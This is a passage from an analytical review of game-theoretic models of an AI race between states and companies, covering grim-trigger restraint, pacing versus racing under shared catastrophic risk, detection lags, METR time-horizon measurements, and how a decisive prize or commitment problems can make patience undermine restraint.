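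Abraham and colleagues first consider states that commit to one pace for the whole race. The expected number of interim payments is p/(1 − p), so mutual care is worth 60 + 5p/(1 − p) to each state. Being hasty against a careful rival is worth 66 + 8p/(1 − p), which is more at every value of p. In general, mutual care is an equilibrium between such states only if

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

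In a prisoner's dilemma the left side is positive, so being hasty alone would have to earn less than mutual care before AGI arrives. If F were 4 instead of 8, mutual care would be an equilibrium for p above 0.86. A long wait for AGI does not help sustain mutual care if haste is also more profitable during the wait.

Retaliation changes this. If both states play grim trigger, Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint, after cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, is

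c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

With the example's numbers, the two courses of action have these values:

| p | Always careful | Hasty once, then mutual haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.1 | 64.0 |

Grim trigger sustains restraint only when p, the chance that the race continues for another round, is above about 0.42, so it works at p = 0.5 and fails at p = 0.3. A state that cheats gains 6 if AGI arrives in the same round and 3 if it does not. It loses something only if AGI does not arrive, because only then can the rival retaliate. At p = 0.3, there is a 70 percent chance that the race ends before the rival can do so.

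If p is 0, states are certain that AGI will arrive this round, so they have no later rounds to protect. As p approaches 0, the terms multiplied by p disappear and the condition becomes c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the one-shot test for mutual care.

Abraham and colleagues do not discount later rounds separately. If the states in the example also had a discount factor δ of 0.9, the lowest workable p would rise from 0.42 to 0.47.

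The result is more sensitive to the payoffs. The next table varies one payoff at a time and gives the highest per-round chance of AGI arriving, 1 − p, at which grim trigger still sustains cooperation.

| Change to the example | Highest chance of arrival per round |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A is 200 instead of 100 | 31% |
| x is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 33% |
| c is 5 instead of 10 | 35% |
| F is 20 instead of 8 | 23% |

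A change in B can have the opposite effect. If the second state could easily copy the winner and so got 50 instead of 20, the advantage of haste would be no larger than the danger, and restraint would be possible however likely arrival was.

Abraham and colleagues argue that stable cooperation is possible for large enough p as long as C is greater than D. D is the most questionable of these numbers, because hasty developers may release products sooner and earn more until AGI arrives. In Han and colleagues' race, for instance, two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones.

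If D is 6 in the example, the states earn slightly more per round from mutual haste than from mutual care, and grim trigger works only when the chance of arrival is between 14 and 50 percent. Above 50 percent, retaliation is likely to come too late. Below 14 percent, the states expect to collect interim payments for so long that permanent mutual haste is too mild a punishment. A distant AGI encourages restraint only if haste is unprofitable in the meantime, which is doubtful for commercial AI.

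Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and reports that each makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

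In Abraham and colleagues' game, repetition can add a restrained equilibrium to the unrestrained one. The two RAND papers therefore differ on the effect of repetition, though the states in their models also have different actions available. A longer contest is not necessarily safer.

### When the end draws nearer

Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of arrival but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, see little reason to assume a constant chance of continuing, and show how much can depend on that assumption.

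In one example, each player gets 2 a round if both are careful and 0 if both are hasty, while a lone careful player gets −3. The discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards 0.5 without ever reaching it. If a lone hasty player gets 4, grim trigger requires a discount factor of 0.5, so both players can stay careful forever as long as the decline is slow enough. If a lone hasty player gets 5, grim trigger requires 0.6, and the discount factor eventually falls below that for good. From then on, neither player is careful, and by backward induction neither is careful in any earlier round, even though the game has no last round.

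The same thing can happen in the race to AGI. Suppose each round lasts a year, and the chance that AGI arrives starts at 10 percent and rises by ten points a year. If the chance levels off at 50 percent, grim trigger can sustain restraint throughout. If it levels off at 60 percent, restraint is impossible from the sixth year onwards. If both states foresee this, they will be hasty from the first year, when the chance is only 10 percent.

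This makes the 58 percent limit in the first example much less reassuring. Restraint can fail even when neither leader believes AGI is imminent, if both expect it to become imminent eventually and each knows the other does. Real governments are less certain about the future than the states in this example, so some restraint may survive.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that haste affects who develops AGI first but not when it arrives, which is odd in a model of acceleration. If haste brings AGI closer, a state that cheats also leaves its rival less time to respond. At p = 0.5, cheating would become worthwhile if haste raised the chance of arrival from 50 percent to about 87 percent.

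In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race ends when one player chooses to deploy AGI, not by chance. A player that is ready to deploy can therefore end the race before its rival can retaliate. The probability that the system is safe depends on when the player deploys it.

### Catching and punishing a breach

In the RAND model, each state sees what the other did as soon as the round ends, so a round is best understood as the detection lag, the time it takes one state to find out what the other has done. That may be longer than a year. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived is 49 percent after two years and 34 percent after three. In the example, restraint would survive a detection lag of two years but not one of three.

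States may also fail to notice a breach. If an unnoticed breach has no consequences for later play, restraint is worthwhile at p = 0.5 only if the other side notices at least 75 percent of breaches. At p = 0.8, 25 percent is enough, because there is more time to retaliate and more to lose. Better inspections therefore matter most when AGI seems close.

The RAND model may also overstate how well retaliation works, because it assumes that only the choices in the final round affect who develops AGI first. A state that cheated earlier keeps no head start, so once its rival retaliates, the two have equal chances again. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, by contrast, half a step gained by cheating counts until the end.

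Even a small lasting head start can make cheating worthwhile despite permanent retaliation. At p = 0.5, one round of cheating would be worthwhile if it raised a state's later chance of being first from 50 to 54 percent. At p = 0.9, it would have to raise that chance above 80 percent, because mutual restraint would bring the states many more interim payoffs.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between states whose knowledge accumulates and whose choices affect when the race ends. A leader there cannot credibly promise to keep paying a laggard to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to continue the payments. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

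Stafford and Trager find that a leader can sometimes do better by sharing some of its discoveries, because this keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. This supports the idea that retaliation depends on a state's position as well as its willingness to respond. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

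A state must also be willing to punish. In the RAND model, a state is willing because once its rival is permanently hasty, both states face the danger c anyway, and joining the race at least restores equal chances. But Abraham and colleagues recognise that two hasty states may create more danger than one.

The extra danger could strengthen deterrence or ruin it. Grim trigger fails in the case of p = 0.3, but it would work if mutual haste lowered each state's payoff by between about 16 and 27 while lone haste still lowered it by 10. Retaliation would then be severe enough to deter a breach and still worth carrying out. Above 27, the injured state would do better to stay careful while its rival rushed ahead, so its threat to race forever would no longer be credible.

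As under tit-for-tat, the prospect of forgiveness can weaken the threat of permanent retaliation. At p = 0.5, permanent retaliation leaves each state with an expected 53 from the following round onwards, while a return to mutual care would give each 65, so a state considering cheating may expect the two governments to reconcile.

### Dealings after AGI

In the RAND model, the first state to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B, regardless of what happened earlier. A state that won by breaking its promise gets the same reward as one that won by luck. In a great-power rivalry, however, the losing state might still impose sanctions, build up its forces or refuse to cooperate on other dangers.

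Suppose a state that is hasty in the final round later suffers a loss L from its rival's response. At p = 0.3, where grim trigger fails, an L of about 2.6 is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Even if AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, an L of 6 is enough, because a state gains only 6 by being hasty alone (66 − 60). Both losses are small compared with a first-mover payoff of 100.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) finds the same minimum for a different kind of penalty, a stake that players can forfeit. It shows that in a game with a known end, no scheme can sustain mutual cooperation if the stake is smaller than the gain from cheating in the final round. Neither patience nor a longer game lowers that minimum.

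Benoît and Krishna take a more general approach, treating a repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game" of any form or length. A wide range of outcomes is possible if the series is long, the players are patient, and the end-game contains a severe enough threat. Such a threat requires the end-game to have more than one equilibrium, so that the players can settle on a bad one after a breach and a better one otherwise.

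Relations between the United States and China after AGI would be such an end-game. If those relations could turn out well or badly depending on how the race was run, both governments would have a reason to behave carefully even in what they thought was the race's last round. A losing state could probably make a rival that cheated give up 6 percent of the value of winning if it kept its nuclear weapons, its trade and its own AI programme, but not if it had lost all three.

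## Shared danger in a race that nobody wins

The RAND models end when one state develops AGI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two developers can keep improving their AI forever, and the game ends only if a disaster ruins both of them. The developers are profit-maximising companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

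AI companies have shown some interest in mutual restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion paper, quotes two chief executives who discussed a pause in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support one if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

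### Outrunning safety

In the September model, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A developer's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which includes alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. Safety therefore advances more slowly than the capability of a developer that races, and catches up when the developer pauses.

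Let D be how far the more capable developer's capability is ahead of safety. There is no danger when D is zero or less. When D is positive, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as D grows. If development pauses while D is positive, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, developer i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

Here α measures how much a developer gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so equal progress benefits both. The developers discount later profits at rate r, and a higher r means less patience.

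The two economists compare a racing pattern, in which both developers always go at full speed, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, a developer that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far to go beyond safety before it waits. Once the developers are level with each other and with safety, both advance at speed g and there is no danger. If safety is too far behind, waiting would take too long, so they race even in this pattern.

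At first, developers respond only to the two current capabilities and the current state of safety, not to how these came about. An equilibrium in such strategies is called Markov perfect. In this equilibrium, a developer can respond to a rival's lead but cannot punish a breach after its effects have disappeared.

### Two cutoffs

The danger of a race usually grows as it goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the safety line worth exactly as much as the real one. Per unit of current profit, two developers who start level at that line get

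1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever, and

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) under mutual racing than under mutual pacing, but mutual racing adds a disaster rate of λ. If λ is smaller than the extra growth, mutual racing pays more. Permanent pacing then cannot be an equilibrium, because a developer can secure at least the mutual-racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

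The second cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces, so the leader gains the full (1 − g)α in growth by racing. It prefers to slow down for a while only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

| Effective hazard λ | Patterns that can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
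| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both developers prefer mutual pacing and can still end up racing, much as in a trust dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, in which the danger grows in proportion to D. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so both patterns are possible. Mutual pacing from the safety line is worth 0.4 to each developer, and mutual racing is worth 0.345.

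Suppose one developer is at the safety line, slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against 0.10. If it slows to the pace of safety while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. What happens next decides whether slowing was worthwhile:

| Leader's choice | Rival's behaviour after drawing level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Paces too | 0.3699 |
| Slow down, then race | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |
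| Race from the start | Keeps racing | 0.3448 |

If the rival always races, a leader that slows down is safer for a short time but loses its lead. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. A leader that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, but will find out when the rival catches up, should slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will pace. This threshold is low, as it is in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

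A larger lead makes waiting less attractive. In this example, a leader whose rival is more than about 0.29 behind does better to race forever than to wait at the safety line, even if the rival would pace after catching up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead has the opposite effect, because a strong leader will probably win even if it pauses. In this example nobody wins, and pacing means letting the rival draw level. American officials who want to keep a lead over China would find that hard to accept.

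### Danger, patience and progress in safety

Fudenberg and Koh prove that greater danger, more patience and faster progress in safety all favour pacing. Each either widens the range in which pacing is an equilibrium or leaves it unchanged, and either narrows the range for racing or leaves it unchanged.

A higher disaster rate makes racing worth less. Patience also matters, because the danger is worst late in a race, when capability is furthest ahead of safety, and patient developers care more about what happens then. In the example, lowering r from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, even though the technology is unchanged. This exceeds the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the disaster rate were the same however far capability was ahead of safety, patience would not affect the cutoffs.

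Faster progress in safety makes a race less dangerous, which encourages racing, but it also reduces what a developer gives up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong, provided that each further step beyond safety adds no more danger than the one before. In the example, racing is still possible if g rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If g rises to 0.7, the effective hazard falls to about 0.62, but the upper cutoff falls below that, to 0.6, so pacing is the only equilibrium. When danger grows slowly enough with distance beyond safety, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

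The assumption that α is greater than β is doubtful for military rivals. Two companies can both profit from better AI, but two armies that improve equally may leave neither side safer. As β approaches α, the lower cutoff approaches zero while the upper one stays at (1 − g)α. Two such states would gain almost nothing from a mutual race, so even a small danger would make mutual pacing better for both. Each would still be tempted to race if it expected the other to, unless the danger were large. The middle range, where expectations decide the outcome, would therefore be wider for two armies than for two companies.

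### What a memory of past conduct adds

If developers can base their choices on past play, they can use grim trigger, which punishes racing with permanent racing. If the disaster rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. With the profits described above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. The threat of retaliation cannot make developers pace permanently if they would both rather race.

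Memory makes other forms of cooperation possible, and some of them are dangerous. If r + λ is less than α, and a constant hazard lies between the two cutoffs, developers can take turns racing while the other waits. Each accepts its rival's turn because its own will follow and because a breach would start a permanent race. With r = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6, mutual pacing is worth about 1.4 to each developer, while taking turns is worth more than 5, even though it means repeatedly running ahead of safety. As with the folk theorem, repeated dealings can sustain an arrangement that suits the players but isn't safe for anyone else.

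Fudenberg and Koh also calculate a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date. It holds in every equilibrium that starts level at the safety line, provided that r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of full speed. Because a disaster would end both developers' profits, each one's wish to survive gives its rival some protection if the rival pauses. Neither developer will therefore accept an equilibrium that gives it less than it could secure by pausing.

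At the other extreme, when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), perpetual racing is the only outcome from that starting point. With α at 2 and β at 1, r + λ would have to exceed 5, which requires very impatient developers. If developers are patient, a hazard below the lower cutoff still rules out permanent pacing, but perhaps not every form of restraint.

### How late a response can come

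The analysis so far assumes that each developer sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a government may never announce a military system. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed detection lag, L. A new model stays hidden for that long and brings neither profit nor danger until its release.

A developer that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival then retaliates by racing too, but it never closes the gap, as in Han and colleagues' race.

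Take the same example with a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the safety line. Cheating is then worth

(1 − exp(−2.4L))/2.4 + exp(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term covers the period in which the rival still paces, and the second covers the race that follows. Cheating is worth 0.345 if detection is instant and 0.417 if it never comes. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it lasts only if the detection lag, L, is no more than about 0.61. With a lag of that length, the cheat's lead is about 0.3, and its profits during the race that follows are about 36 percent higher than in an even race.

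The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Constant disaster rate above safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At rates below 0.5, pacing fails at any lag. At rates of 1.0 or above, a developer would not want to run ahead of safety even if its rival never found out. Patience also helps. At a rate of 0.9, lowering r from 3 to 2 extends the longest lag at which pacing works from 0.61 to 0.98.

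With a lag, mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, no matter how great the danger. If two racers are level and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the disaster rate does not fall. High danger can make restraint possible at any lag, but does not guarantee it.

These lags are hard to convert into calendar time. If developers discount profits at 10 percent a year, one unit of time in the example is 30 years, and the longest lag at a rate of 0.9 is about 18 years. But mutual racing would then raise profits by only about 3 percent a year, which is a poor description of AI. The model also requires r to be greater than α − β, so it cannot represent two patient developers whose profits would both grow very fast in a race.

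### What a hidden lead could amount to

Measurements of AI progress help show how much a lag of several months could hide. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, a model with a hidden lead of six months would have a time horizon about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). If the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours, the hidden model's would be about 85 hours.

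A six-month detection lag gives the cheat a six-month lead only if the honest side has stopped completely. If the honest side continues at half speed, as in the example, the cheat gains a three-month lead and a gap of about 1.8 times. A threefold gap would require a lag of a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change would put the six-month gap at about 2.9 to 3.6 times. But some errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

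A threefold gap also does not always mean the same thing. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons do not measure how much military or economic power a lead would bring, and a government would need to know that to judge whether cheating is worthwhile.

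Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR. Such openness can be partial. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

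A rival that trusts the evaluator can learn something from its conclusions alone, but a rival that doesn't has little it can check. Two governments would face a more serious version of this problem, since each would have to trust an evaluator with access to the other's secrets.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless until release is also questionable. A model in internal use can already speed up research, and a dangerous one might cause a disaster before anyone outside knew it existed. The benefits and risks of cheating would then both come sooner, which could either strengthen or weaken restraint.

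### When faster detection makes things worse

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a less reassuring result because it assumes that a developer that stops can never restart. In that model, the danger comes from advancing AI, not from having it, so it ends once both developers have stopped. Each developer learns that the other has stopped after a random delay.

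Even with instant news, the developers do not stop at the best moment. With the same kind of profits and a disaster rate that rises over time, they stop when the rate reaches α, although both would do better to stop at α − β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, they continue until the disaster rate is twice what would be best for them. They stop too late because each developer counts its own gain from continuing and ignores the harm to its rival.

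Slow news can prevent them from stopping at all. With a constant disaster rate λ greater than α, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1 and λ = 1, which gives a limit of 15 units of time. If a unit is a year, that limit seems generous, but it depends on racing carrying a 63 percent chance of disaster every year. At λ = 0.6, or a 45 percent chance a year, the limit falls to seven years.

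They then suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops. Two ordinary developers could agree to stop on the same day. Each would be tempted to continue until it saw that the other had really stopped, and faster news makes this safer, because the developer that waits finds out sooner. If each thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is of the ordinary type, the results with λ = 1 are as follows, for average delays of up to four years:

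- With a delay of more than about 2.3 years, stopping together on an agreed day is an equilibrium, though so is racing forever.
- Between about 0.56 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because waiting for confirmation is too attractive and stopping first is still too risky.
- Below about 0.56 years, it is worthwhile to stop first, because an ordinary rival will soon notice and follow.

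This shows that better monitoring does not always help, but it applies to a narrow case. In the example, the harmful middle range disappears once each side thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that the other would stop. The result also assumes that stopping is permanent. A government that pauses training can usually start again, so a false promise by its rival would delay it but not put it out of the race. Dismantling data centres or dispersing a research team would be closer to the irreversible choice in *Racing to Ruin*.

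### Adding a decisive prize

In both papers, a developer that falls behind keeps earning profits, and its rival's lead is lasting but never decisive. The September model therefore fits a rivalry over commercial AI or gradual military improvements better than a race that leaders expect to end in domination.

The table of detection lags would probably change most. If a lead of 0.2 let its holder win outright and g were 0.5, a cheating state could gain that lead in 0.4 units of time, so a lag of 0.4 or more would let it win before its rival responded. At a constant disaster rate of 1.2, which otherwise lets pacing survive any lag, the cheating state would face a 38 percent chance of disaster before it won. Cheating would still be worthwhile if victory were worth at least 0.83 at the time it came, about twice the 0.4 from permanent pacing. If states expected a prize that large, shared danger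 alone would no longer make long lags tolerable.

The ceiling on the chance of disaster would also be in doubt. It depends on a developer being able to pause and still do reasonably well, because its rival wants to survive too. In a race for domination, a state that paused might lose everything even to a cautious rival, without any disaster.

The effect of faster safety progress would depend on what winning required. If winning required a certain lead over the rival, faster safety progress would probably still help, because the honest side would be moving faster and the cheat would have to spend longer in the danger zone to pull away. If winning required a fixed level of capability, such as superintelligence, better safety would make a sprint to that level less dangerous, and could encourage one.

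Patience is even less certain to help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient developers hold back because they care more about the dangers late in a race. If the prize were permanent, they would also care more about the benefits of having won.

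## Why a lasting prize can turn patience against restraint

If leaders expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage, they expect a shorter rivalry, so the threat of later retaliation deters them less. They also expect everything they receive in later years to depend on who wins now.

A shorter rivalry makes restraint harder to sustain, but patience still helps. If the rivalry in the original prisoner's dilemma has a 40 percent chance of ending each year, grim trigger sustains restraint between two states with a δ of 0.9 but not between two with a δ of 0.8. When later payoffs depend on who wins now, patience can instead undermine restraint, because a state that cares more about the future has more to gain from winning.

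### Racing for a permanent prize

Suppose two states share a benefit worth 100 a round. While neither races, each gets half and spends 20 on arms to guard against the other, which leaves it 30 a round. Either state can start a race, which the other then has to join, and each has an even chance of winning. Both get nothing in the round of the race. After that, the winner gets all 100 each round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

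Restraint is worth 30/(1 − δ) to each state. Racing is worth 50δ/(1 − δ), because the average payoff of 50 a round begins one round later. Racing is therefore better if δ > 0.6. At δ = 0.5, restraint is worth 60 and racing 50. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 300 and racing 450. Retaliation cannot change this, because the calculation already assumes that the rival joins the race, and the loser cannot punish the winner.

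Racing is better than sharing in this example because it ends the cost of guarding against a rival, not because the prize is large. An even chance of 100 is worth 50, the same as each state would get by sharing peacefully without arms. If arms cost 10 instead of 20, δ would have to exceed 0.8 for racing to be better, and if neither state needed arms, racing would never be better. For AI, the equivalent cost is what each government spends on data centres and military systems only because the other might get ahead.

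Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, gave an early model of this reversal. They found that conflict wastes more when the players value the future more, when resources can grow faster, and when fighting effort has a stronger effect on who wins. Their players could not negotiate a settlement, so the model leaves open whether patient rivals would make a deal if they could.

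McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, allowed deals. In their model, two sides can divide a prize Y peacefully in each round, but they cannot make a binding agreement to stop arming. Arms cost them eA and eB a round. A fight destroys a part X of one round's prize and eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no arms afterwards. The two sides fight if

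δ > X/(eA + eB + X).

The formula compares a single loss, X, with the arms spending that both sides would otherwise continue forever. It does not depend on one side being in decline or misjudging the other.

Patience can also make peace more expensive. When McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose how much to arm, more patient sides armed more because they would lose more by being weak. Suppose the prize is 100 a round, a fight destroys half of one round's prize, and extra arms have only a small effect on the odds (m = 0.1 in their formula). Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases each side's arms spending from about 24 to 49 a round.

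The reversal can occur even when the future is only one period long. In a survey of the economics of conflict, Garfinkel and Skaperdas gave a two-period model in which a war damages the disputed resource in both periods. If arms have their strongest effect on the odds of winning and the players give the second period half the weight of the first, they prefer war when it destroys less than about 14 percent of the resource. The threshold rises to 20 percent if they weight both periods equally.

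### Disaster, defeat and temporary leads

Racing to build powerful AI could also end in a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If the chance of this is q, racing is better only if δ(1 − q) > 0.6. At δ = 0.9, a state would still race if q were just below one third. A more patient state would accept slightly more risk, but never more than 40 percent.

The winner's advantage may also be temporary. Suppose it lasts one round, after which both states return to 30. A state that races gives up 30 now and gains an average of 20 next round, which is worth 18 at δ = 0.9, so racing leaves it worse off. If the advantage lasts two rounds, the gain is worth 18 + 16.2 = 34.2, and racing leaves it better off.

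| How long the advantage lasts | Racing pays if δ is above | Highest acceptable chance of disaster at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Never | None |
| 2 rounds | 0.82 | 1% |
| 5 rounds | 0.62 | 13% |
| 10 rounds | 0.60 | 23% |
| Forever | 0.60 | 33% |

A fairly short lead can justify racing when the race is safe, but it can justify hardly any risk of disaster, because a disaster would also destroy the peaceful years after the lead ends. Leaders who take large risks for a lead of a few rounds are probably overestimating how long the lead would last.

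The length of the race matters too. If it took five years and brought in nothing until the end, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would compound to 0.59 over the whole race, and even a permanent prize would not be worth racing for.

So far losing has been worth nothing, but being conquered could be much worse. If the loser suffered −50 a round, an even chance of victory would be worth 25 a round, less than the 30 from restraint, and no amount of patience would make racing worthwhile. Fearon similarly argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that when weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, the states that care most about survival may fight less.

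Fear of defeat gives a state a reason to start the race if moving first improves the odds. Suppose the state that starts the race wins 60 percent of the time. Starting is worth an average of 40 a round and joining late is worth only 10, so a state with δ above 0.75 would rather start a race than hold back. A state that expects its rival to start one has even more reason to go first.

A peaceful rivalry may also bring benefits that victory would end. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) studied two states that can trade only if they avoid war. If trade added 10 a round to each state's payoff in the example, racing would be worthwhile only with a δ above 0.8, instead of 0.6. If trade added 20, racing would not be worthwhile at any δ.

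Patience also makes a state care more about a permanent disaster. The two effects can be closely balanced in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, where the winner and the loser each receive a single payoff when AGI arrives. The example used payoffs of 100 and 20. If these stand for permanent benefits of 10 and 2 a round, valued at δ = 0.9, the same benefits are worth 200 and 40 at δ = 0.95. With a 50 percent chance of AGI arriving each round and the other payoffs unchanged, grim trigger sustains restraint at 0.9 but fails at 0.95. But if the loss from the added danger is also permanent, it doubles too, from 10 to 20, and restraint survives. Whether greater patience encourages a race therefore depends partly on whether leaders think the harm would last as long as the prize.

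### Promises a winner could break

Two states that spend heavily on arms could save money by agreeing to disarm, and two states in a dangerous race could agree to stop, but a commitment problem can prevent both agreements. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. They cannot make peace without a sheriff, because neither can trust the other's promise. Fearon argues that a longer future does not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed once may never be able to respond.

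In the worked example, two disarmed states would get 50 each. Suppose one secretly rearms and tries for permanent victory, succeeding with probability w. The attempt is worthwhile if 100wδ > 50. At δ = 0.6, the state would need an 83 percent chance of success, but at δ = 0.9 it would need only 56 percent. A more patient state, with a higher δ, is more tempted to betray the other here because it places more value on the lasting gains from victory.

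Fearon cites a 1991 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that states worry about relative gains (gains compared with a rival's) when a rival could use them to attack. In that model, cooperation collapses if the losses from fighting are low enough to make it a real option, and becomes possible again when those losses are too high. By this reasoning, China's larger profits from an AI product should worry Washington mainly if China could turn them into a usable military advantage. Expecting AI to be decisive makes that seem more likely, so even ordinary trade in AI could look dangerous.

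*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to be generous later, so its rival may attack while it still can. The paper also describes a separate cause of war, where deterring an enemy forever costs more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. The worked example has this second structure, and a sudden breakthrough in AI could create the kind of power shift behind the first.

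Fearon's model of preventive war shows how patience enters the decision. States A and B divide a benefit of 1 each round. If B rejects A's offer, they fight at a cost of c to B, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability p₁ this round and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next round on. Once A is stronger, it will offer B only what B could expect from fighting, which is 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) a round. Even if A gives B the whole benefit this round, B prefers to fight now when

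(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right, so patience makes B more willing to fight.

Suppose a state would have an even chance in a war today but only a 10 percent chance after its rival's breakthrough in AI. At δ = 0.5, it would not fight, however small its losses from war. At δ = 0.9, it would fight if those losses were worth less than four years of everything in dispute, and at δ = 0.95, less than nine years. These figures give the weaker state nothing after the first year, because the stronger state can later take everything unless the losses from war would be fairly low. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than these thresholds, which gives a nuclear-armed rival a strong reason not to attack but a weaker reason not to sabotage a data centre.

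*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. The argument holds only if both governments expect the breakthrough and believe it would be decisive. If only the leader expects it, the laggard has no reason to attack in advance.

Better information does not necessarily solve a commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain became more certain in 1939 that it could not satisfy Hitler, and chose to fight. Inspectors in a Chinese or American laboratory could show how close a system was to completion, but not how its owner would use it ten years later. They might still detect a violation early enough for the other side to catch up.

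### Two experiments with an eliminated loser

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma generally find more cooperation when the game is likely to continue. But in games where the winner of a fight takes everything afterwards, experiments have found less cooperation when the game is likely to continue.

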